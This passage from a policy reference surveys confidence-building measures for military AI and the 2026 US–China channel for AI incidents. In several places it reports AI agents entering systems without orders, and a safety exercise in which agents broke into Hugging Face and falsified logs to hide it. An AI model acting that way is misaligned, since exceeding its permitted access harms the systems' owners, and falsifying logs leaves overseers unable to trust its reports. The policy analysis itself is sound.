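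## The measures proposed and what each would require

Most of the concrete proposals come from four lists. CNAS published the earliest, by Horowitz and Scharre, in 2021. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues reported the measures for foundation models from the 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Puscas put ten suggestions to government delegates in 2024. Anand and Nagaich (2026), a retired general and a colonel of the Indian army, wrote the newest list for the United Service Institution of India, a defence think tank.

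The lists overlap a good deal, and the measures on them differ most in how much a government has to reveal. A government can make a promise about where its drones will fly while revealing little about their software, but describing the software's weaknesses could help an enemy defeat it.

### Rules for machines in disputed areas

Horowitz and Scharre suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 naval agreement, in which armed forces would agree on how their autonomous aircraft, ships and vehicles behave when they meet a rival's. The parties could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries could consult each other, possibly over a hotline during an incident.

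Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the rules that European states developed for war at sea between the twelfth and nineteenth centuries. Governments could not direct a warship or privateer once it had sailed, so they agreed beforehand which ships it could attack, how ships should mark themselves, and what should happen to cargo and crew. Governments similarly cannot direct a drone that has lost its radio link.

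The rules would have to be simple enough for engineers to write into software and for a rival to recognise from outside. One possible rule is that an autonomous ship fires only if someone fires on it first. A government could announce this on its own, much as a driver might declare that she will keep to the right and advise others to do the same. Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that a state would harm its own interests by breaking. The ban on killing soldiers who surrender works this way, because an army that ignores it gives the enemy a reason to fight to the end.

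A shoot-second rule depends on the software recognising an attack correctly. In the UNIDIR scenario where an air defence battery mistakes glare for missiles, both sides would have believed they were firing second. A safer version might let uncrewed systems retreat but not return fire, although a navy might not accept losing expensive ships that way.

The agreement would disclose only where machines operate and how they should behave. The two militaries would need radar or patrols to track the machines, a working communication line between their commands, and tests showing that the software follows the rules without a radio link. They would also have to agree which machines the rules cover. Even then, they might not comply. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued.

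**Marking.** A military could show that a vehicle is autonomous with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. Fighter pilots similarly tip a wing to show their missiles, but a symbol painted on a drone doesn't prove what software it carries. Rivals would therefore need a strong reason to mark honestly, and Horowitz and Scharre do not identify one. Many systems also switch between modes of operation, and some operators have misunderstood the autonomy of their own equipment. Horowitz and Scharre also mention reserving certain models for certain behaviour, as some air forces keep nuclear-capable aircraft distinct from the rest.

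**Off-limits areas.** States could keep autonomous systems out of a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that several countries claim. Radar could show whether they complied, provided the ban covered every uncrewed vehicle. The difficulty is political, because the places where an accident would be most dangerous are often disputed territory, and a government may fear that staying out will weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre think the idea is most promising where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have arrangements to keep their forces apart.

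Puscas suggests a code of conduct for autonomous weapons that could combine rules of the road with red lines for deployment. Horowitz and Scharre warn that vague wording in a broad code could weaken momentum for anything more specific, while precise wording could break up the talks or lead countries to start rival ones, as arguably happened with cybersecurity. They add that a state that cut its own programmes because it trusted the code would suffer if others cheated. Democracies may be more exposed to this because their bureaucracies tend to make them keep the agreements they sign.

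### Hotlines and incident reports

A hotline for AI would work like older hotlines, except that the caller might have to explain what a machine did. Shoker and colleagues think it could help establish who or what caused an escalation, and let each side state its red lines before the other crosses them. It would require each side to be willing to answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues add that with three major military powers, one might try to exploit a crisis exchange between the other two.

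Anand and Nagaich propose that each state name separate contact points for technical, policy and diplomatic matters. This makes sense for AI because an engineer can explain why a drone turned left but cannot promise that the air force will not retaliate. The three officials would also have to reach one another quickly at home, and Norway's lost rocket notice shows how demanding that can be.

Incident sharing means reporting accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them, as aviation and health care already do. Public databases of AI incidents also exist, though in 2023 they relied mainly on journalists. The workshop's participants wanted a similar database for international security, focused on unusual weaknesses and on behaviour that developers had not expected. Delegates at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop raised a related idea, a way for states to signal that a system had behaved unexpectedly.

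There is no settled definition of an incident. Shoker and colleagues distinguish a model found to have a dangerous new ability, such as designing a toxic agent, from people misusing a model on a large scale, for instance to spread disinformation. Some relevant military accidents don't involve AI. In 2017, confusion over new touchscreen controls contributed to the collision of the USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died. A database limited to AI would leave out the collision, although its lesson about confusing controls also applies to AI.

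The false report about the Chinese ship is a harder case. If the United States had promised to share AI incidents with China, an honest entry would have revealed that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel, which few governments would volunteer. Other industries use anonymity, encryption, confidentiality agreements and trusted intermediaries to protect those who report incidents. Anonymity would help less here, because only a handful of countries operate some kinds of military equipment, so the description of an accident may identify the country involved.

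Sharing is therefore more likely to begin among allies. It would need an agreed form, domestic rules that let officers report without risking their careers, and an organisation with the money and staff to check the entries. Shoker and colleagues suggest modelling that organisation on the computer emergency response teams used in cybersecurity.

### Disclosures about systems and procedures

Governments could publish anything from general principles to the training data of a particular system. Publishing a national strategy reveals the least. In early 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Officials who want more testing can cite such a document to their colleagues, which is useful even if no foreign government believes it. Horowitz and Scharre warn that principles seem insincere when a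 state's conduct plainly contradicts them. Puscas would encourage more states to write strategies, but accepts that strategies do not open a channel between adversaries or explain how anyone would handle an incident.

A defence ministry could name the officials who approve the development and use of worrying capabilities, and say which capabilities need their approval. Shoker and colleagues think this could reassure other countries without giving away intellectual property. For example, if a neighbour knew that an air force needed a minister's consent to send out an armed autonomous drone, it would be less likely to see an unarmed one as a threat.

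A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. Puscas suggests that states publish how they carry out these reviews and which departments take part, and that they pay to train reviewers in countries that lack trained reviewers. The United States already promotes the practice but keeps its reviews of particular weapons secret. A review of weapons would probably miss software that only drafts reports, like the chatbot in the ship case.

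A state could also publish how it tests military AI while keeping the results secret, or work with others on common standards. This requires a testing programme worth describing, which many states lack. The benefits vary with the system and the buyer. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) includes data from a tabletop exercise on procurement, which compares assurance priorities across capabilities and regions.

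System cards are documents in which AI companies describe what a model is for, where it fails, and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. Shoker and colleagues want the cards for military systems to also cover the danger of relying too much on those systems, so that outsiders could interpret an accident. They cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described as a lethal autonomous weapon used in Libya. The description was controversial partly because outsiders could not tell how the people and the software had worked together.

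Cards have weaknesses even in civilian use. Many are posted on websites for programmers, in language that diplomats may not follow. Some describe the base model, but the public can use only a version with further safety training, so people outside the developer cannot repeat the tests. Rival militaries would have additional reasons to exaggerate or understate what a system can do.

Anand and Nagaich propose registries of algorithms, accessible collections that explain how AI systems work and what data trained them. This is hard to reconcile with their view that expecting hostile states to declare their real capabilities would be "utopian", because an honest registry would reveal those capabilities. They consider measures about behaviour much more realistic.

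Romansky cites the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as a working example of compulsory disclosure, though it excludes systems made only for military purposes. Developers must document their research and testing and show the records to the authorities on request. The Act reduces uncertainty because companies know the requirements while a product is still in development. The same approach would not work between rival states, because no authority has the right to request their records.

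### Learning and practising together

Several measures would build common knowledge. Technical experts could meet to agree on terms and safety standards, drawing on civilian ones, and Anand and Nagaich would add a common glossary. Participants would have to disclose very little. The meetings can drag on, as earlier talks on definitions did, so the experts would do well to start with the terms needed for notices and incident forms.

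Military officers could also meet regularly. Puscas imagines annual exchanges about doctrine and rules of engagement, in which officers work through scenarios that might escalate and then share the conclusions at home. The exchanges would cover uses of AI other than weapons too. Private talks put less pressure on both sides to look tough than public statements do, and they let officers ask follow-up questions. Horowitz and Scharre concede that such talks are hardest to arrange when trust is lowest.

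Tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, can reveal where two governments' emergency procedures clash. Rivals could hold them through the unofficial meetings of experts known as Track II. These experts do not speak for their governments and cannot commit them to anything, which limits both the risk and the benefit. Some later take government jobs and bring what they learned with them.

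Joint red-teaming, in which participants attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does, is harder between rivals. NATO's cyber defence centre runs an annual exercise of this kind, Locked Shields, and in 2022 more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries took part. According to Shoker and colleagues, testing a foundation model often means discovering what it can do, which requires little background in machine learning, so diplomats and officers could join in. But no military is likely to invite a rival to attack software it would use in a war. A shared civilian model, or one built for the exercise, would be more realistic.

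AI companies could also share test data, such as sets of requests that a model should refuse, including questions about making a chemical weapon. Small developers who cannot hire their own specialists would benefit most. This measure would require action from companies rather than armed forces, but export laws restrict some of the information, so companies often avoid it. The tests cover only known dangers and do not prepare a model for a compound that a future system might discover.

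Horowitz and Scharre compare joint civilian research on AI safety to the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, in which American and Soviet crews cooperated in space despite their countries' missile rivalry. The two countries could dock their spacecraft without sharing warhead designs, but AI safety research is not always so easy to separate from weapons.

A more basic obstacle is that negotiators may not know what companies in their own country have built, as the workshop's participants observed, so they can hardly give assurances about it.

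### Marks of origin on video and text

In March 2022 a fake video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Provenance methods would help people recognise such fakes by recording where a file came from and who edited it. An industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC develops technical standards for this. The stronger methods tie the record to the file cryptographically. Watermarks, which hide a pattern in an AI system's output, are weaker. In tests that Shoker and colleagues cite, ordinary image compression removed some watermarks. Attackers can also add a watermark to an authentic recording to make it look fake.

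Governments could attach a secure record to their own official messages, since they cannot expect everyone who makes fakes to label them. Shoker and colleagues note that a state could commit to this alone. A rival that received a video of a president ordering an attack could then check it for the record. The rival would need software to do this and a habit of checking before it acted. The measure discloses nothing about weapons, which makes it one of the least demanding on the lists, but some states value fakes because others cannot trace them.

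### Limits on what AI may do

Nuclear operations are the clearest candidate for a limit. Horowitz and Scharre discuss an agreement that humans must decide every nuclear launch, which would rule out automatic retaliation. A government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders may want retaliation to be guaranteed, and the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this reason. Without that guarantee, leaders might be quicker to launch on an uncertain warning. On the other hand, the agreement would prevent a malfunctioning machine from starting a nuclear war.

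Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do the other side little harm, because states would probably sign only if they already kept humans in charge. If so, the agreement would change little about what its first signatories do. It might still reassure them, and it would give newer nuclear powers a reason to explain their procedures.

They also consider a ban on arming uncrewed submarines, bombers and fighters with nuclear weapons. Ordinary missiles would be exempt because they fly only one way. As of 2021, they knew of no state that had deployed such a platform, and it is easier to give up a weapon that nobody has than to scrap an existing one. Russia was the most likely to object, since its officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber. This ban would be easier to check than a promise about launch decisions because compliance would depend on physical facts, such as whether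 a bomber has a cockpit and crew.

Puscas suggests that, outside the nuclear field, states agree on the uses they consider most dangerous and jointly declare that they will refrain from them. Romansky proposes choosing those uses with a method based on the EU's AI Act. The Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, and attaches strict conditions to high-risk ones. It requires labels on chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. Military talks could likewise prohibit some systems and permit others on conditions. As Romansky acknowledges, the scheme fits military AI imperfectly because almost everything armies do is high-risk. States would have to rank dangers within the high-risk category, and they may agree on little beyond nuclear command.

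Someone would have to maintain such lists. Puscas suggests a UN group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI. Romansky wants an oversight body that could help with outside audits and common testing methods, but she expects it to have no power to punish. She thinks a panel of experts, perhaps convened by UNIDIR, is more likely in the short term. Participants at the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop wondered how to attract members, and suggested that states that accept monitoring could get access to shared testing facilities and data. This would interest countries with few facilities and little data, but the United States and China already have plenty of data.

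### When reassurance reveals a weakness

Many of these proposals share a problem, because the information most likely to explain an accident is often what an enemy would most like to have. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) concludes that states are unlikely to adopt measures as intrusive as system cards, because admitting a system's limits or biases would expose gaps in their forces.

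An example with invented numbers shows how disclosing a flaw can reduce the risk of conflict. A navy knows that its recognition software confuses fishing boats with patrol craft in fog. Each year there is a 2% chance that the software causes an accident with a neighbour's boat, and 20% of such accidents would lead to shooting. If the navy had already disclosed the flaw, the neighbour would find its explanation easier to believe, and only 5% would lead to shooting. Disclosure would therefore cut the yearly risk of shooting from 0.4% to 0.1%.

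But there is also a 1% chance each year of a deliberate war, in which the neighbour would use the flaw to slip patrol craft past the navy in fog. Disclosure is worthwhile only if the extra damage it causes in that war would be less than 30% of the damage from an accidental clash. Wars usually do more harm than clashes, so most navies would not disclose the flaw.

Suppose instead that the navy says only that its patrols use recognition software and that an officer confirms every warning shot. If this lowered the chance of shooting to 10%, the yearly risk would fall to 0.2%. The navy would get two-thirds of the benefit without revealing anything about fog. By this estimate, disclosing procedures looks more attractive than disclosing performance.

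Shoker and colleagues are more hopeful about sharing safety research. They argue that a model's performance and its safety are separate fields of research, so companies and states can cooperate on safety without sharing advances in capability. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a rival that learns to test AI properly will have weapons that work better, so a government has to decide whether it fears an adversary's reliable systems more than accident-prone ones.

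Whether AI safety work also improves weapons depends on the kind of work. Training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents does not improve missiles, but making image recognition work despite snow, smoke or deliberate camouflage does, because the missiles can then be used in more conditions. Rivals could therefore share refusal tests fairly freely, but they would probably discuss robustness only in general terms.

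Software also changes quickly. An air force can update a fleet of drones overnight without altering their appearance, so a yearly exchange of information, like the one for biological laboratories, would often be out of date when it arrived. Announcing every update would overwhelm the recipients and show them how fast a state's programme was moving. Promises about behaviour, such as giving notice of a stray drone, remain valid when the software changes.

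### What a rival can check

Behaviour also has the advantage that others can watch it. Suppose the two neighbours have agreed to announce all drone flights near their border, and radar operators notice any given flight 60% of the time. A government that hid one flight would have a 40% chance of escaping notice, but if it hid five, the chance that all of them went unnoticed would be about 1%. Hidden software changes produce no radar track, so watching for longer does not help detect them.

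Miotto, who works at the OSCE, applies this thinking to the Vienna Document. He argues that a country whose neighbour sends drones with AI navigation along the border may care less about whether the software works than about why the drones are there and whether they signal a more aggressive posture. His measures would therefore deal with hardware and its deployment. States could copy the document's existing exchanges on military spending, doctrine and weapons development. Research on cybersecurity partly supports him. Even unfriendly states may exchange doctrines, but they are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises.

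He limits his approach to the kinds of weapon the document covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, so it excludes warships and nuclear command systems. He doubts that states will update the document soon, given Russia's war against Ukraine, and suggests voluntary measures that borrow from it.

Miotto reports considerable uncertainty about whether anyone can test military AI well enough to confirm that it behaves as its designers intended. If the owner cannot be sure of this, it cannot prove it to a rival. Shoker and colleagues explain that attempts to control the misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware, especially advanced chips, because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. They expect hardware controls to be insufficient, since better algorithms and openly available models let people do more with the chips they have. Counting chips in data centres would also reveal little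 about a small program on a drone.

| What a government might claim | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Our drones stay ten kilometres from the border | Radar tracks | Whether software or a pilot kept them there |
| Our nuclear bombers always carry a crew | The aircraft itself, if inspectors may see it | How far the crew relies on software |
| Our duty officers answer the hotline at any hour | Regular test messages | Whether the message reaches a commander |
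| We test every AI system before use | The published procedure | Whether the tests took place, and their results |
| A human decides on every nuclear launch | Almost nothing | What the software tells that person, and how much time is left |
| This drone runs the software we described | Almost nothing without access to the code | Every later update |

Romansky argues that CBMs can work without verification, because exchanging information may build trust by itself. This is true of a hotline, which people can use without checking anything. The argument is less persuasive for declarations about software, because a rival cannot tell a true one from a false one and may discount both. The space experts' test of who could confirm that a state had carried out a measure is a better guide for such declarations.

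### The measures set against the six risks

The table below uses UNIDIR's six categories of risk. The ratings are this reference's own reading of the proposals, and others could reasonably rate some of them differently. "Direct" means the measure would act on the risk itself, and "some" means it would help indirectly or in certain cases.

| Measure | Safety | Cyber-security | Human–machine interaction | Miscal-culation | Escalation | Prolifer-ation |
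|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement, with notice of deployments | – | – | – | Direct | Direct | – |
| Marking and off-limits areas | – | – | – | Some | Some | – |
| Hotlines and contact points | – | Some | – | Direct | Direct | – |
| Incident sharing | Direct | Some | Some | Some | – | Some |
| System cards and registries | Some | – | Some | Some | – | – |
| Testing methods and legal reviews | Direct | Some | Some | – | – | – |
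| Military dialogues and tabletop exercises | – | – | Some | Direct | Direct | – |
| Joint red-teaming and shared test data | Some | Direct | – | – | – | Direct |
| Marks of origin on content | – | Some | – | Some | Some | – |
| Limits on AI in nuclear operations | Some | – | Some | – | Direct | – |
| Stronger national controls on misuse | – | – | – | – | – | Direct |

The proposed measures cover miscalculation and escalation most fully, as one would expect of confidence-building measures. Two directly address proliferation, but both depend on companies and governments wanting to cooperate.

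No proposed measure directly addresses human–machine interaction, and the proposals mostly cover it in documents about something else. Automation bias develops inside a headquarters, where no foreign officer can see it, yet it was a large part of what went wrong with the report on the Chinese ship. A hotline would have helped only after the boarding had begun. A better measure might be for governments to tell one another their rules for reviewing AI output. For example, they might promise to label AI-drafted intelligence reports, as Lin-Greenberg suggested, and to have a second analyst check the original sources before anyone plans an operation. This would reveal no weakness in the software. A rival could not verify that the rule was being followed, but the rule would protect the rival's ships even if it did not believe the promise.

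Cybersecurity gets nearly as little coverage. Shoker and colleagues deliberately left out cyber risks because other forums already deal with them. Neither Horowitz and Scharre's list nor Puscas's ten suggestions contains a specific promise not to tamper with another state's early-warning software in peacetime, although Puscas's broad proposal for limits on high-risk uses could include one. A targeted state may be unable to tell spying on such software from preparing to sabotage it, so a government that wanted to keep spying would hesitate to sign such a promise.

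Intrusions that nobody ordered make the gap more serious. If an AI agent at one headquarters entered another country's supply database without orders, its government would naturally use the existing cyber contact points to explain, but the explanation would be hard to prove. The agent's own log would be the best evidence, but it might also show the other side which passwords the agent had found and what else it could reach. The two governments could agree in advance which parts of a log they would hand over, and to whom.

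## The US–China channel for AI incidents

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military database without orders, the US government would need to explain this to the Chinese government quickly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents, but the few sentences they have published about it do not mention armed forces.

### What the two governments agreed

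An earlier understanding covered only nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made that commitment in 2022. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), published four months before the statement, argued that the US commitment put Beijing in a delicate position, because Washington could seem to be coaxing China into making the same promise.

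China agreed anyway, but the promise covers only the final decision. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the promise an important point of convergence, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. She also saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

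The 2026 agreement came out of trade talks. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The two sides wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway AI agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Trump seemed less eager for change, saying before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

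Each government published its own account within a day of the summit's end. The Chinese wording below comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The American wording comes from *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026), as quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

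| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

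Neither passage defines an incident or identifies who would send and receive messages. The dialogue is seventh of the eight results on the Chinese list, which separately states that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". The new term could cause confusion, although the White House treats it as a synonym for AI. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an officer who took the word that way might not think a stray drone was an "SI incident".

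In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described covers far more than the 2024 statement, but it is looser, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it and Bessent did not explain which operations are major. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship that spring would have met that standard, since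 people circulated the false report and planned the operation.

None of the written statements after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from the Xinhua news agency, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military operations. Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

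The two sides had set the next AI dialogue session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is not clear whether that session took place or what it produced. The Korea Times had expected "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting. If so, the exchange happened on time, and its known results on AI are Bessent's remark, Xi's call for human control and Trump's promise of guardrails.

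### What the channel needs in order to work

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither was drafting a rule, but applying their ideas literally to four incidents shows how much the choice of threshold matters.

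| Incident | Reported under Triolo's trigger? | Reported under Chan's? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a foreign ministry's database and changes nothing | Yes | No |
| An agent shuts down a foreign hospital by accident | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty software takes a drone across a border | No | Only if it does serious damage |
| A false AI-written report nearly leads to the boarding of a ship | No | No |

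Both triggers fit civilian incidents better than military ones. A military threshold might instead be whether the other side could mistake an AI error for a deliberate act. This would cover the drone and the first intrusion, but it would not cover the false report, at least until American forces had boarded the ship.

Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, wants the two governments to agree on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The consequences for failing to report will be the hardest to settle in a voluntary arrangement.

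A government can only share incidents it knows about. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could go first while Washington moves slowly.

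A law for companies would not cover a military analyst like the one in the ship case, so armed forces would also need an internal reporting rule. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could prevent some incidents, while reporting rules only speed up notification.

Someone has to determine whether an unusual intrusion came from an AI agent acting outside its operators' control or from a hacker using one. Triolo suggests dedicated technical specialists, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

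It is less clear which part of each government they should serve. Bessent and He led the first round, and preparations for the second also ran through the trade talks. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility. A warning about a military system might therefore reach finance officials first. One advantage of the arrangement is that the trade teams meet often. But by late September the two countries had extended their trade truce only two months past 10 November, and a collapse in the trade talks could interrupt the AI dialogue too.

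**Protection of secrets.** Triolo observed that how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A full explanation of a break-in might expose an unreleased model, or a security hole that others could use. Neither government is inclined to be generous. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

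A short fixed form might avoid part of the problem. It could list the network addresses the agent used, when the agent started, whether its owner has stopped it, and whom to call. It could leave out the model's design and how the agent got in. The receiving country could then search its own networks.

A crisis channel needs someone who will answer. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls on the military line about the Chinese balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University traces such failures to China's rigid hierarchy, in which junior officers cannot take the initiative with American counterparts. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, she wrote that nobody in the system wants to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If she is right, Beijing would have to authorise a duty officer in advance to send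 at least a holding message, because better equipment alone would not solve the problem.

The US and Chinese militaries have been talking more. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed maritime and air safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for this sort of regular contact. Unannounced test calls would show whether anyone would pick up the phone during a crisis, which scheduled meetings do not.

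### How much a message can prove

Suppose an AI agent disrupts a country's radar network, and officials there think an accident and an attack are equally likely. The numbers here are illustrative. The officials expect the other government to send a message calling it an accident after 90% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30% of attacks. Out of 100 cases, the 50 accidents would produce 45 messages and the 50 attacks would produce 15. So 15 of the 60 messages would be false, and receiving one should lower the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 25%.

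If an attacker would send the message just as often as an innocent government, the message changes nothing. The table adds three other situations.

| What the officials see | How often after an accident | How often after an attack | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "accident" message | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| A message that attackers send just as often | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| No message, from a government that normally replies fast | 10% | 70% | 88% |
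| No message in the first hour, from a government that usually takes days | 91% | 97% | 52% |
| The other side stops the agent on request and gives a list of the systems it entered, which proves accurate | 60% | 5% | 8% |

The two rows about silence show what Freeman's point could mean in practice. If Beijing usually takes days to reply, Washington can infer almost nothing from an hour without a message. But American officials who expected a fast answer would put the chance of an attack at 88% when it should be 52%. A slow channel that one side believes to be fast could therefore be worse than no channel. Each side should tell the other how long its replies are likely to take, and occasional test calls would show whether those estimates were accurate.

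The last row is the strongest evidence because an attacker could offer the same help only by giving up much of the attack, but it arrives less often than a message. An agent's log alone would be weaker evidence because agents can falsify logs, as those in the Hugging Face exercise did. The officials would need to check the list against records on their own machines.

The result also depends on what the officials believed beforehand. If they put the chance of an attack at 90%, as they might in a crisis, the same message would lower it only to 75%. This is a reason to send the evidence with the first message rather than wait for someone to ask for it.

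### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, published more specific ideas shortly before the September summit. Each wrote a national perspective for Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026).

Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications or on strategically important infrastructure. Otherwise the target might be unable to tell whether an attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Her rule would still permit attacks that a human had approved, so it is more modest than a ban on hacking nuclear command systems and probably easier to accept for governments that want to keep that option.

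Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and health care. He also calls for a military hotline devoted to AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what has happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

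"Still investigating" may be the most useful of these messages, since it is often the only one either side can honestly send in the first hour. Judging by the table above, it also has limits, because an attacker could send it just as easily. In the exchange that Jiang describes, even a prompt call might come too late unless both militaries had also programmed their software to pause before retaliating.

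An earlier paper from the same dialogue, Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, separates measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that limit the harm once one has begun. Sisson's rule is the first kind and Jiang's hotline is the second. The rule could also discourage governments from using the hotline, because a government that had promised never to let AI start such an attack would be admitting a broken promise if it reported that an agent had done so. The promise should probably come with an understanding that accidents reported promptly do not count as breaches.

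Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy. The experts' own experience suggests this will be difficult. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, they drew up parallel American and Chinese lists of terms so that each team could understand exactly what the other meant. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, which convenes the dialogue with Brookings, favours starting with another joint exercise, the hierarchy of risks that Sisson suggested. This is close to UNIDIR's approach, except that the two sides would have to rank the dangers, which Puscas's taxonomy does not do.

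Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them in September. Bessent's remark in November is closest to Jiang's red lines, but it included no definition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and calls working them out "homework" to do before a disaster.

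### Is the arrangement too thin to matter?

Scepticism about the channel is mostly about its missing details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted after the September summit that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Trump's guardrails were just as vague two months later. The channel also does nothing to slow the competition that makes accidents more likely.

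Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks, judges the arrangement as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control, because it has no enforcement or verification and would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. She thinks it could still reduce opacity and help the two rivals talk in a crisis. She is hopeful because neither government wants to stumble into a war started by AI, even if both want to win the AI race, and because Washington and Moscow agreed on such measures during the Cold War.

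She is cautious about the comparison because the geopolitics and the technology have changed. She says arms control for AI is difficult because cheating is hard to detect, states are reluctant to disclose what they have, nobody knows how large the military advantages will be, and the technology moves fast. Except for the difficulty of detecting cheating, these obstacles matter less for a channel. Officials can use one without revealing an arsenal, and explaining an accident does not commit them to slowing down.

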